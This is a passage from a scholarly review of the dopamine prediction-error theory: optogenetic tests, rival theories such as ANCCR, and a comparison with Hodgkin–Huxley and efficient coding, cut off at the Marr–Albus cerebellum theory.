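where R₁ is the last reward, R₂ the one before it, and so on. With α = 0.5 the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. A neuron that encodes the error should therefore respond positively to the present reward and negatively to past ones, with older rewards counting for less. Bayer and Glimcher analysed 50 neurons, with an average of 292 trials each, to find which weighting of present and past rewards best predicted the firing rate just after a reward. The result was the present reward minus a weighted average of recent ones, as the theory says. They could even estimate the learning rate. No earlier test had put the neurons' arithmetic at risk to this degree, because the weights could have come out in any pattern.

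But this held only when the outcome was better than expected. When it was worse, the firing rate carried little information about how much worse. Bayer and Glimcher measured the response to unexpected water in a 150-millisecond window. At the cells' background rate of 5.3 spikes per second, such a window holds about 0.8 spikes. The water raised the rate to about 26 per second, or roughly 4 spikes in the same window. The rate therefore has much more room to rise than to fall. A longer window might recover some of the information, since the pauses that Hollerman and Schultz measured lasted about 0.4 seconds. Bayer and Glimcher suggested that a different system in the brain might carry the negative errors.

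The monkeys' behaviour also complicates the theory. Once their eye movements were inside the rewarded interval, they hardly adjusted the timing to get more water, even though the neurons went on signalling how each reward compared with the average. So a signal can be a good prediction error even if the animal makes little use of it at that moment. When animals did learn, recordings alone could not show that the bursts caused the learning, because in every experiment up to 2005 the surprise that drove the neurons could have driven the learning by some other route. To find out, experimenters had to produce or suppress the bursts directly.

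## 2005 to 2026: causal tests of the dopamine theory and its rivals

Drugs that block or boost dopamine could not show whether the bursts themselves cause learning, because the drugs act for much longer than a burst, which lasts one or two tenths of a second. Optogenetics removed this obstacle by letting experimenters switch chosen neurons on or off within milliseconds. They use a virus to make the neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then control them with laser light from an optical fibre placed nearby.

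### Adding an error with light

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used optogenetics in a blocking experiment. They trained 28 rats to enter a port for sugar water whenever a sound played. After about two weeks, they paired the sound with a flashing light for four days and gave the same reward. Because the sound already predicted the sugar, it should have blocked learning about the light. In one group, a laser excited the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area for one second each time sugar arrived. One control group got the same laser treatment but lacked the light-sensitive protein that lets the laser excite the neurons, and another got the stimulation between trials.

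The next day the rats saw the light alone, without sugar. The first time it appeared, the rats that had been stimulated at the time of reward spent more time in the port than either control group (p = 0.005 and p < 0.001, where p is the probability of a difference this large or larger if the stimulation had no effect). Averaged over all three appearances, the difference between the groups just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.055). The stimulation therefore taught the rats about a cue they would otherwise have ignored, but the statistical evidence is not overwhelming.

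Steinberg and colleagues then tested the opposite kind of error by replacing the sugar with water, which normally makes rats lose interest in the sound. Rats whose dopamine neurons were excited when the water came kept visiting the port much more than controls. A day later, without the laser, they still reached the port sooner than controls but no longer spent more time there. When nothing followed the sound, stimulation again slowed the loss of responding, and the next day the stimulated rats still reached the port sooner and stayed longer.

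The stimulation could also have produced these results by acting as an extra reward. Rats will work for such stimulation, and in the Rescorla–Wagner rule an extra reward makes the error positive, as a burst would. Steinberg and colleagues tested this by stimulating rats while they drank one of two equally liked flavours of sugar water. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, so the stimulation apparently did not make the sugar more valuable. The pulses lasted several times longer than a natural burst, however, so ordinary bursts may not have the same effect.

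Other experiments tested the parts of the theory that this one left out. In 2016 Chun Yun Chang, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues briefly silenced dopamine neurons when rats received a reward and found that the pause acted as a negative error, causing the rats to unlearn. If dopamine signalled only novelty or importance, pausing it should not have this effect. In 2020 Etienne Maes and colleagues asked whether the burst at a cue is an error, as the TD equation requires, or a prediction. If it is an error, suppressing it should prevent secondary conditioning (learning from a cue that is already valued). If it is a prediction, suppressing it should also stop the valued cue from blocking learning about other cues. Suppression prevented secondary conditioning and left blocking intact, as expected if the burst is an error.

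Stimulating dopamine neurons also changes how they respond. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in monkeys that paired two pictures with the same juice but added stimulation after one of them. The neurons began to respond more strongly to that picture, and the monkeys learned to choose it within 20 to 25 repetitions. In *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction*, Dudman reports that stimulation at the time of reward can reinforce reward-seeking, even at natural intensities, but that stimulation did not work as a substitute for a cue.

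### How the neurons subtract

A reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, and in 2015 Neir Eshel, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons perform this subtraction. They gave mice drops of water from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, sometimes without warning and sometimes after an odour that predicted water but not its amount. Suppose a neuron fires 2, 6 and 10 extra spikes for small, medium and large unexpected drops. If expectation subtracts 2, the responses become 0, 4 and 8, but if it divides by 2, they become 1, 3 and 5. The odour lowered the recorded responses by a roughly constant amount across drop sizes, so the neurons were subtracting.

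Eshel and colleagues also looked for the source of the subtracted signal. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, dopamine neurons make up about 60 per cent of the ventral tegmental area, and most of the others release the inhibitory transmitter GABA. These GABA neurons fire in proportion to the expected reward, whether or not it comes. Exciting these GABA neurons reduced the dopamine neurons' responses by subtraction, and silencing them made the bursts to expected rewards larger. The second result is hard to interpret quantitatively because only some of the GABA neurons had the light-sensitive protein, as *Minimal Circuit Model of Reward Prediction Error Computations* points out. The dopamine neurons also responded a little to expected water, possibly because it came on only 90 per cent of trials.

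In 2016 the same laboratory reported that the neurons' response curves are scaled copies of one another. A neuron that responds more strongly to surprising water also has a larger drop in its response when the water is expected. If the scaling were exact, every neuron would carry the same error at a different scale, and a few neurons would be enough to read it.

The TD error requires a second subtraction, between the value of one moment and the value of the next. In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) studied the connections between dopamine neurons and the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, the structure deep in the forebrain where most dopamine axons end. They combined large-scale recordings with patterned stimulation to see how the circuit carries out each step of TD learning, and concluded that it is hardwired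 to do so.

### Ramps

The TD theory predicts brief bursts and dips in dopamine, but in 2013 Mark Howe, Ann Graybiel and colleagues found that dopamine in the striatum rose slowly as rats ran through a maze towards a reward. This rise looks more like the value of being close to the reward than like a prediction error.

With ordinary discounting, the TD error, γV(t+1) − V(t), should be zero on the way to a guaranteed reward. If the reward is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the values of the last few steps before it are 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9, each 0.9 times the next. But if value rises more steeply near the reward, through 0.30, 0.45, 0.68 and 1, the errors are 0.11, 0.16 and 0.22, so the error ramps up too. A slow ramp in dopamine can therefore reflect either value or TD error.

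HyungGoo Kim, Uchida and colleagues tested the two readings against each other in 2020 by moving mice through a virtual corridor. Teleporting a mouse closer to the reward should raise dopamine to a new level and keep it there if dopamine signals value, but produce a brief burst if it signals the TD error. They saw the burst. Moving the scenery faster made the ramp steeper, as expected for a signal that depends on the change in value. This is good evidence for the TD error, because the two readings predicted different results in an experiment nobody had done before.

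It leaves open why the ramp persists. A learner that gets a positive error at every step should raise its estimates until the errors disappear. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, had explained an earlier ramp as an average of errors from uncertain rewards, but that explanation does not apply when the reward is certain. One proposal is that the animal is never quite sure where it is, and sensory feedback keeps correcting its estimate. Another is that learned values decay between visits. Either would explain the ramp, but each adds an assumption that needs its own test. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* adds the constraint that ramps appear only when the time between trials is short relative to the trials. Its predictions came from the retrospective theory described below, and a TD model would have to explain why the pause between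 trials matters.

### Movement, novelty and the content of a reward

Dopamine neurons respond to things other than reward. In 2016 Howe and Daniel Dombeck found that some dopamine axons in the striatum of running mice were active when the animal sped up, and that different axons responded to reward. In 2019 Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues recorded neurons in the ventral tegmental area of mice navigating a virtual maze. Some responded to the animal's speed or position and others to visual cues, but most responded to the reward.

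Rachel Lee, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these responses are pieces of a single error. Suppose the brain estimates value by adding up features of the situation, V = Σ wᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the strength of a feature, such as position or speed, and wᵢ is its weight. If there are N neurons and neuron i receives only feature i, its error is

δᵢ = r/N + γ wᵢφᵢ(t+1) − wᵢφᵢ(t).

Adding these over all neurons gives the ordinary TD error, so target cells that pool many axons still get the right signal. Each neuron responds to changes in its own feature, but all of them respond to reward. Engelhard and colleagues had found roughly this pattern before the model was proposed. The model would be easier to test if anatomists could show which features reach which neuron.

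An older explanation for dopamine responses to new cues is that animals give every new cue a small positive value in advance, because new things sometimes turn out well. The cue's first appearance then produces a positive error, and when no reward follows, the value falls and the response fades. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, saw this pattern in mice, where new but neutral cues released dopamine and repetition reduced the response to baseline. But *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports that dopamine axons in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, did not respond to new odours until water had followed them, while those in the tail of the striatum responded strongly at once. The starting value would therefore have to differ between regions and perhaps between kinds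 of cue, so this account explains little unless someone can predict the value in advance.

A more basic problem is that value is a single number, while animals learn which reward a cue predicts. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues. The cues became associated with the particular events that followed, including events with no value, but did not acquire value of their own. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented the cue after the reward. When they inhibited dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue, rats did not form the associations they otherwise would have. Learning about specific events would fit the 2013 blocking result as well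 as the original interpretation does, since a rat that has learned that the light predicts sugar will also go to the port.

One extension gives each feature of the world its own error. If M_j(t) is the expected discounted future amount of feature j, for example of sugar, the error is

δ_j = φ_j(t) + γ M_j(t+1) − M_j(t),

which is the TD error with the feature in place of the reward. It implies that different groups of dopamine neurons signal different surprises, and Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, reported that groups of neurons do carry this information.

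In *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area*, Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023) found a related problem with how the model represents time. Several chains of moments running in parallel fitted their recordings better than the single chain that Montague and colleagues had assumed in 1996.

### The backward shift

For two decades, recordings showed the response to the reward shrinking and the response to the cue growing, but they did not show the error moving gradually backwards from the reward to the cue.

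Modellers could already explain the missing shift. In basic TD learning, each error corrects only the value of the moment just before it. Sutton and Barto also described a version in which each error corrects the values of all recent moments, with a weight that is multiplied by γλ for each step back in time, where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a cue is followed by a middle step and then a reward of 1, with λ = 1, γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The first reward raises the values of both the cue and the middle step to 0.5. On the next trial the error is 0.5 at the cue, 0 at the middle step and 0.5 at the reward, so the response appears at the cue without passing through the middle step. The missing shift was therefore not evidence against TD learning in general, although it removed one of the theory's most distinctive predictions.

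In 2022 Ryunosuke Amo, Mitsuko Watabe-Uchida, Uchida and colleagues reported that as mice first learned that an odour led to water, the activity of their dopamine axons moved gradually earlier in the interval. If others can reproduce this shift, it is strong support for the TD model, because few other theories predict it. But a study published the same year did not find it in mice under similar conditions. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* also reports a mismatch in timing with a simple TD model, which predicts that the responses to the odour and to expected water change together. In the ventral striatum, the response to expected water fell within a single session, while the response to the odour took weeks to grow.

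### Many predictions instead of one

The extensions so far explain awkward results. Two others began as methods in machine learning and made new predictions about neurons.

Will Dabney, Zeb Kurth-Nelson, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed in 2020 that dopamine neurons do not all use the same expectation. In their model, predictor i changes its value by α⁺ᵢδ when the error is positive and by α⁻ᵢδ when it is negative. Suppose a reward is 10 or 0 with equal probability. The predictor stops changing on average when α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, so

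V = 10 · α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻).

A predictor that learns three times as fast from better-than-expected rewards as from worse-than-expected ones settles at 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, the values from many such predictors describe the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average.

The model predicts that each neuron should have its own reversal point, the reward size that produces neither a burst nor a dip, and that neurons that respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones should have higher reversal points. Dabney and colleagues found both patterns in Eshel's recordings from mice, which were made for another purpose. They also reconstructed the approximate distribution of the water rewards from the neurons' responses. The result is hard to reconcile with the 2016 report that neurons' response curves are scaled copies of one another,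 because scaling a curve does not move the point where it crosses zero. The differences between reversal points are small relative to the noise in a spike count, so replication matters more than it would for a large effect.

Paul Masset, Uchida and colleagues made a similar argument about time in 2025. With a discount factor γ of 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 in one second and a reward of 2 in two seconds both have a value of 0.5, so a single predictor cannot distinguish them. A second predictor with γ = 0.9 gives them values of 0.9 and 1.62. Neurons with different discount factors could therefore together encode both when a reward is coming and how large it is. Masset and colleagues estimated each neuron's discount factor from its responses to odours that predicted water after delays of 0.6 to about 9 seconds. These estimates correlated with the same neurons' discount factors in a virtual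 corridor. Also that year, Margarida Sousa and colleagues combined the two ideas and reported that dopamine neurons represent both the size and the timing of future rewards.

### Looking back from the reward

The most serious rival drops the prediction error. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that an animal meets many cues and few rewards, so predicting what follows every cue is a lot of work. After a reward, the animal can instead search its memory for what came before the reward. They propose that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, such as rewards and cues that have turned out to cause rewards.

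The algorithm, called ANCCR (for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), has four steps:

1. Each time a reward arrives, check which cues came shortly before it, and keep a running average, P(cue ← reward), of how often each one did.
2. Compare this with how often the cue would have come before a randomly chosen moment. A cue that precedes rewards no more often than chance probably does not cause them.
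3. Convert the backward association into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule, P(cue → reward) = P(cue ← reward) × P(reward)/P(cue).
4. Combine the two directions into a net contingency and adjust it for other possible causes. When a cue's contingency passes a threshold, the cue counts as meaningful, and the animal starts to look for the causes of the cue as well.

Suppose an animal hears 100 tones in an hour and gets 20 rewards, 18 of them just after a tone. The backward association is 18/20, or 0.9. The forward prediction is 0.9 × 20/100, or 0.18, which matches the direct count of 18 rewards after 100 tones. If all rewards stop, the forward prediction falls to zero because the reward rate does, but the backward association stays at 0.9 because the animal updates it only when a reward comes.

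ANCCR reproduces most of the classic findings in simulations, including blocking and the effects of reward size and probability. Jeong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions in which the theories make different predictions. They ran eleven tests in mice while measuring dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where support for the prediction error theory had been strongest.

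In the simplest experiment, Jeong and colleagues gave inexperienced mice drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest at first and then fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response rose in every mouse. It was also larger after a long wait, but a reward that comes later than expected should produce a smaller error. The rise is the hardest result for TD learning to explain, because no prediction error can exceed the error for a completely unexpected reward. A defender could argue that the mice were learning to recognize the signs that a drop had arrived. Jeong and colleagues replied that the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. This shows that the mice wanted the sugar water, but not how quickly they detected it.

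In ordinary conditioning, where mice received sugar three seconds after a tone, the dopamine response to the tone was near its peak before the mice began to lick in anticipation. Lengthening the delay to nine seconds did not reduce the response, although discounting predicts that it should. Dopamine also did not dip at three seconds, when the sugar used to come. Once the sugar was withheld, the tone kept triggering dopamine release well after the mice had stopped licking. Adding unsignalled sugar between trials reduced the response to the tone faster than withholding sugar did.

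The remaining tests examined sequences of tones and sugar. When a second tone sounded before the sugar for the first had arrived, dopamine rose a little, whereas a TD model that restarts its clock at each tone predicts a dip. The dopamine response did not move gradually backwards from sugar to tone. When two tones preceded the sugar, the responses to both grew together. Every mouse still learned about the first tone when Jeong and colleagues suppressed dopamine from the second tone until the sugar.

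Many of these results count against a particular TD model, not against the TD error itself. The dip at the second tone comes from the assumption that a new tone cancels the old prediction. Long eligibility (a high λ) would let a reward teach the animal about the first tone directly. Jeong and colleagues acknowledged the "unlimited flexibility in assuming the state space used by animals", where a state space is the set of situations the animal distinguishes. Their data support their conclusion that TD learning with conventional state spaces fails. The flexibility is as much a problem for the theory as a limit on their result, because a theory that can fit any data with the right choice of states cannot be refuted.

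### Contingency, and two rounds of replies

The dispute then centred on contingency, meaning how much a cue changes the chance of a reward. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, taught rats that two cues predicted two different foods, then also gave one food for free. The rats then approached less in response to the cue for that food. This is hard to explain with a single number for value, because free food should raise the background value for both cues.

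Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed an experiment to distinguish ANCCR from TD learning. They taught 30 mice that odour A led to water 75 per cent of the time and odour B never did. One group then also got water without warning on trials that had been blank. Another group got the same extra water, but after a new odour, C. In both groups the chance of water after A stayed at 75 per cent, the chance without A rose from 0 to 50 per cent, and the share of rewards that followed A fell from all to half. A theory based on any of these numbers should predict the same results in both groups.

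They behaved differently. Mice that got unannounced water licked less after odour A and their dopamine response to A fell. Mice whose extra water followed odour C kept licking, and their dopamine response fell much less. (The paper's abstract describes this response as unchanged, but the recordings show a small, statistically significant drop.)

In TD learning, the response to A is the discounted value after A minus the value just before it, γV(after) − V(before). If these terms are 0.6 and 0.1, the response is 0.5. Unannounced water makes any moment between trials more valuable. If that raises V(before) to 0.3, the response drops to 0.3. When odour C precedes the water, the next reward is always at least a few seconds away, so V(before) rises less.

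This explanation depends on how the model represents the time between trials. A model that ignored this time predicted no drop in either group, and one that timed it perfectly predicted a drop in both. A model with one unchanging background state reproduced the pattern only with implausibly steep discounting. The best was a "belief-state" model, in which the mouse is in either an early "wait" state or a later state in which a trial may begin, and becomes steadily more confident that it is in the later one. Licking supported this model, since mice that got unannounced water stopped licking after odour B and then gradually resumed.

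Jeong and colleagues had complained about the flexibility that allows four models for one data set. Qian and colleagues partly answered the complaint with a recurrent neural network, whose activity at each moment depends on its earlier activity. They gave it only the odours and rewards and trained it with the TD error. It reproduced the mice's responses and developed states like those of the belief-state model. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), interpreted the findings as reaffirming the TD theory against recent challenges.

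Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues replied in a 2026 preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They argue that mice treat odours A and C as partly the same cue because both precede water. If so, a partly shared odour cue still preceded every reward in Qian's second group, which would protect the association with A. As evidence, they point out that Qian's mice learned about C unusually fast. The argument is reasonable, but ANCCR did not originally include generalization between cues, so adding it is the same kind of repair as adding a state.

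Their new experiments are more informative. ANCCR implies that withholding rewards hides a memory without erasing it, and that only a reward that arrives without the cue can erase it. Jeong and colleagues taught mice that tones A and B were each followed by sugar half the time. One group then heard only A, without sugar, until they stopped licking. Another heard A without sugar, mixed with rewarded trials of B. After B too had gone unrewarded, both tones were followed by sugar again. Mice in the first group recovered their response to A within a few trials. Mice in the second group took as long to relearn it as they had to learn it originally, and 40 per cent never recovered it. Suppressing dopamine for five seconds after each reward on B trials preserved the memory of A, as expected if dopamine at reward controls the erasure.

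TD modellers usually explain fast recovery by supposing that an animal stores separate predictions for separate hidden contexts, and switches to a new context when rewards stop. One such model could explain the results from the first two groups. So Jeong and colleagues gave another group five daily sessions of A without sugar before the sessions with B and sugar. By then, these mice should have kept the old memory of A intact under the old context, but they still recovered the response to A slowly. Qian's type of network also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups. These results strongly support the retrospective theory, but they come from a single preprint by the group that proposed it.

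The same preprint discusses a finding by Burwell and colleagues that is hard to reconcile with any theory in which dopamine dips drive unlearning. Removing the dip that occurs when an expected reward fails to come made mice stop responding sooner rather than later. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the dip normally prevents the animal from learning that the cue causes frustration. This preserves their theory by adding another new association, but it does not explain why an artificial pause acted as a negative error in Chang's experiment.

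### Learning rates and actions

In the TD theory, dopamine is the error δ in the learning rule Δw = ηδ. In 2023, Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman proposed that dopamine instead sets the learning rate η, while another signal carries the error. They gave mice dopamine stimulation matched to natural responses. Its effects fitted a network that learns actions directly, with dopamine controlling how fast it learns, but not a model that learns values.

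Blocking tests the idea that dopamine sets the learning rate. If an animal's error is zero, it learns nothing at any learning rate, so stimulation should not have taught Steinberg's rats about the flashing light, but it did. The idea may still be right if the relevant error concerns the rats' actions instead of the sugar, since their actions could improve even after they had learned to expect the sugar.

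Learning rates also matter in the dispute over retrospective learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in direct proportion to the interval. An animal that gets a tenth as many rewards per hour needs about a tenth as many to learn, so the total learning time stayed the same over a twentyfold range in the number of experiences. The rule follows from retrospective learning but not from a TD model that lowers the value of long gaps between trials. Modellers can add the rule to TD learning by hand, but that doesn't explain why it holds.

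Other dopamine signals may concern actions. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues studied the tail of the striatum in mice that chose left or right according to a sound. Dopamine there signalled an action prediction error, the difference between the action the mouse took and how strongly the sound predicted that action. Such a signal strengthens whatever action the animal repeats, whether or not it is rewarded, and could build habits. The finding is compatible with the TD theory of the accumbens, but it limits the claim that dopamine broadcasts one error to the whole brain. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* offers an account closer to the TD theory, in which predictions take the animal's own actions into account.

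Most of these comparisons use licking to measure what the animal expects. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* objects that models descended from Rescorla and Wagner predict only a hypothetical strength of association and don't specify how that strength produces behaviour. In another preprint, *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue that dopamine drives the response directly as well as driving learning. If they are right, changing dopamine can change licking without the animal learning anything, and some experiments that seemed to test learning need to be re-examined.

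### Did the extensions sharpen the theory?

The claim that brief dopamine signals can drive learning has held up well in experiments that manipulate those signals, and it is also part of ANCCR and the learning-rate account. The dispute is over what the signals measure.

The extensions differ in how easily they can be refuted. Distributional coding and multiple discount rates made the theory easier to refute. The first required reversal points to correlate with asymmetries, and the second required discount factors to carry over from one task to another. Either prediction could have failed. Feature-specific errors are harder to refute, because if a neuron responds to something, a modeller can always add it to the list of features. Hidden states make the theory hardest to refute. Jeong and colleagues could not rule out every hidden-state model, and Qian and colleagues needed several attempts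 to find one that worked.

ANCCR was at first easier to refute, because it stated its predictions for eleven experiments against a named alternative. It now also includes generalization between cues and an association with frustration. Both theories could be tested more strictly by measuring how far a mouse generalizes from odour A to odour C in one task, then using that number to predict how much C protects A in another.

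The recurrent network is the most promising development for TD learning because it learns its own states, so researchers cannot adjust them after seeing the data. It fitted Qian's experiment but failed to reproduce the recovery of extinguished responses, which shows that this version of the theory can at least be falsified.

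## What the three theories shared

The five questions from the beginning, put to all three theories at once, show how unevenly they succeeded.

| Question | Hodgkin–Huxley equations | Efficient coding | Dopamine as TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many phenomena follow from how few assumptions? | The spike's shape and speed, the threshold, the refractory period and more, from one set of constants | Response curves, receptive fields and mosaics, from one goal but with new constraints each time | The shift from reward to cue, the dip and blocking, from one formula plus an assumption about how the animal keeps time |
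| Did the theorists fix the parameters on other data? | Yes, under voltage clamp | Scene statistics usually; noise and costs only sometimes | The formula, yes; the representation of time, mostly no |
| Did anyone predict a result before measuring it? | Yes: the gating current, recorded 21 years later | Yes: flat spectra in the cat's thalamus, anti-aligned mosaics | Yes: the burst to an early reward, though the predicted dip did not appear |
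| Does the theory survive intervention? | Yes: changing the sodium outside moves the equilibrium potential as calculated | Rarely tested: cortical cells adapt to new stimuli, but thalamic cells did not | Yes for teaching: added bursts cause learning |
| What would count against it? | Measured conductances that give the wrong spike | A wasteful code, once someone has measured the noise, the costs and the natural input | A response larger than the one to a completely unexpected reward, which one group has reported |

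Of the interventions in the fourth row, replacing sodium tested the equations' description of the membrane, whereas stimulating dopamine neurons tested whether their bursts cause the animal to learn, but not what the bursts measure.

### What, how and why

Some of the unevenness arises because the theories answer different kinds of questions. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) sorts theories by the problem they solve. A descriptive theory summarizes what happens, a mechanistic theory explains how it arises from the parts of a system, and a normative theory explains why it happens by deriving it from a goal and some constraints. The same model can belong to different classes when used for different problems. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations are mechanistic as an account of the spike, but Hodgkin and Huxley offered the conductance formulas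 as a description, and the philosophers' dispute about explanation began with that difference.

Intervention hardly tests efficient coding because the theory is normative. Experimenters cannot remove a goal as they can remove sodium, so the closest they can get is to change the input and see whether the code adapts. Normative theories also have to assume that something has optimized the system, which evolution does not guarantee. Levenstein and colleagues give the example of the mammalian eye. Its photoreceptors lie behind the other cells, so the axons have to leave through a hole that causes the blind spot. Octopus eyes do not have this flaw.

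The flexibility objection to efficient coding is that when an animal falls short of the calculated optimum, a theorist can always add a penalty that makes it optimal again. Levenstein and colleagues describe rats that stayed at feeding sites longer than would have maximized their food. Adding a hidden penalty for leaving made this behaviour optimal, and later recordings and behavioural experiments found that the penalty behaved like regret at giving up an option. Adding it was legitimate because it led to measurements that did not depend on the original calculation.

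The dopamine theory mixes the three kinds. The TD error summarizes the neurons' firing, and learning from it is a sound way to form predictions, but the 1996 theory only sketched the circuit that computes it. *Deep and beautiful. The reward prediction error hypothesis of dopamine* (Colombo, 2014) examines the claim that the hypothesis is deep, elegant and beautiful, and the conditions under which it is a deeper explanation than the incentive salience hypothesis, which Colombo considered its most prominent rival. According to the rival hypothesis, dopamine makes cues and rewards attractive, so that an animal wants them whether or not it likes them.

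One way to show that a theory is deeper than its rival is to derive the rival from it. In 2003 Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague proposed that incentive salience is expected future reward, the V of the TD equations. On this view, dopamine makes an animal more likely to choose actions that lead to reward, and a drug that blocks dopamine would reduce wanting without reducing liking. If they are right, TD theory accounts for the main evidence for incentive salience and adds quantitative predictions. Colombo and Wright (2016), in *Explanatory pluralism*, note that the incentive salience hypothesis had no single model that yielded such predictions.

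Kent Berridge, who developed the incentive salience hypothesis with Terry Robinson, suspected in 2007 that dopamine does not cause new learning. Stimulation experiments since 2013 have largely countered that objection. But in a recent preprint by Hennig and colleagues, dopamine also drives conditioned responses directly, which is closer to Berridge's view than to the original TD theory. On present evidence, the TD theory is the deeper account of learning, but its claim to explain motivation is much weaker.

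### Six possible common factors

All three theories borrowed mathematics developed for other purposes. Hodgkin and Huxley used the physics of circuits and cables, Barlow used Shannon's measure of information, and Montague and colleagues used a learning rule from computer science. Borrowed mathematics has not been shaped to fit the data, although Hodgkin and Huxley had to measure and fit the conductances, the one part that circuit theory did not give them. Such mathematics may still be wrong for the problem, and after forty years Barlow doubted that Shannon's redundancy was the right quantity.

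A second candidate is a preparation (an animal or piece of tissue set up for experiment) that lets researchers control or measure the most important variable. The best example is the squid's giant axon, which was wide enough to hold the wires that kept its voltage constant. The blowfly's monopolar cells were similarly useful for efficient coding, because Laughlin could measure both their responses and the contrasts in the fly's surroundings. But he did this twenty years after Barlow's paper. In the dopamine experiments, Schultz controlled when the juice arrived, but the most important variable was the monkey's expectation, which nobody can hold constant or measure directly. Researchers have to infer it from past rewards or from licking.

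Hodgkin and Huxley limited their claims to the short-term behaviour of an isolated squid axon. Colombo and Wright point out that Montague and colleagues also limited theirs, to brief changes in the firing of dopamine neurons. They did not propose that all dopamine neurons signal only errors or that all learning depends on dopamine. Barlow's hypothesis was broader and covered every sensory relay, but it gained quantitative support only when others applied it to one type of cell under fixed conditions. A theory that starts narrow can still be extended. Levenstein and colleagues recall that when physiologists found spikes that do not depend on sodium, such as the complex spikes of Purkinje cells in the cerebellum, they easily added other voltage-dependent channels to the Hodgkin–Huxley scheme.

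Counting fitted parameters is a misleading way to compare these theories. Hodgkin and Huxley's six rate formulas alone contain more than a dozen fitted constants, while basic TD learning needs only a learning rate and a discount factor. But Hodgkin and Huxley had nothing left to adjust by the time they calculated a spike. A TD modeller still has to choose which situations the animal distinguishes, and this choice can change the predictions more than either parameter does.

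It therefore matters more whether someone has measured the theory's variables separately from the results it predicts. Levenstein and colleagues recommend that theorists supply a "translation function", which states how each term in a model corresponds to something observable. For the Hodgkin–Huxley equations this is easy: V is the membrane voltage in millivolts. In the dopamine theory, the prediction error δ corresponds to the firing rate relative to its baseline, but this is uncertain for negative errors. Experimenters measure reward as millilitres of juice, but Stauffer reviews evidence that the dopamine signal reflects subjective value, confidence and context, which volume does not capture. Efficient coding has the least settled translation, since it does not specify what counts as a neural response. This ranking roughly matches how well the theories did in quantitative tests. Within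 efficient coding, too, the most convincing results came from work that used separately measured scenes.

The last feature the three theories may have shared is that researchers tolerated their early errors. Hodgkin and Huxley published equations that gave the wrong potassium exchange. Dopamine researchers kept the TD theory for two decades although nobody had seen the error move gradually back from reward to cue. Levenstein and colleagues defend this tolerance, arguing that scientists should judge a young theory partly by whether further development could let it explain data it cannot yet explain.

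But the defenders of any failing theory can ask for patience too. Hodgkin and Huxley also checked their explanation of the too-sharp peak against the anode break spike. Dopamine researchers are now divided over how much patience is reasonable. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) concede that the original theory is "probably too simple", because dopamine ramps up, responds to sensory and motor features and influences which actions animals choose, but they would extend the theory. According to an article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, researchers who want to discard the theory complain that it cannot account for new data, while those who want to revise it reply that its rivals cannot account for the old data. Both objections are fair, and a replacement should account for both the old data and the new.

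The three theories also started differently. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted curves first and theorized very little about what spikes are for. Barlow began with a proposed purpose for sensory coding, and quantitative tests came decades later. Montague and colleagues matched an existing algorithm to existing recordings. These cases give no reason to prefer one starting point over the others.

### The Marr–Albus theory of the cerebellum

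Traits shared by three successes may be just as common among theories that did less well. The Marr–Albus theory is a useful comparison because it had many of the same advantages. It concerns the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The output cells of its cortex, the Purkinje cells, receive two kinds of input. In humans, each has about a million synapses from thin axons called parallel fibres, which carry information about what the body is doing and sensing. Each also receives one climbing fibre from a nucleus in the brainstem called the inferior olive.

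David Marr, the author of *Vision*, proposed in 1969 that the climbing fibre acts as a teacher, and James Albus published a similar theory in 1971. In the version that *Learning from the past* describes, an error in a movement changes the climbing fibre's activity, and this alters the parallel fibre synapses that are active at the same time. If x is the activity of a parallel fibre, e the error signal and η a learning rate, its synapse changes by

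Δw = −η e x.

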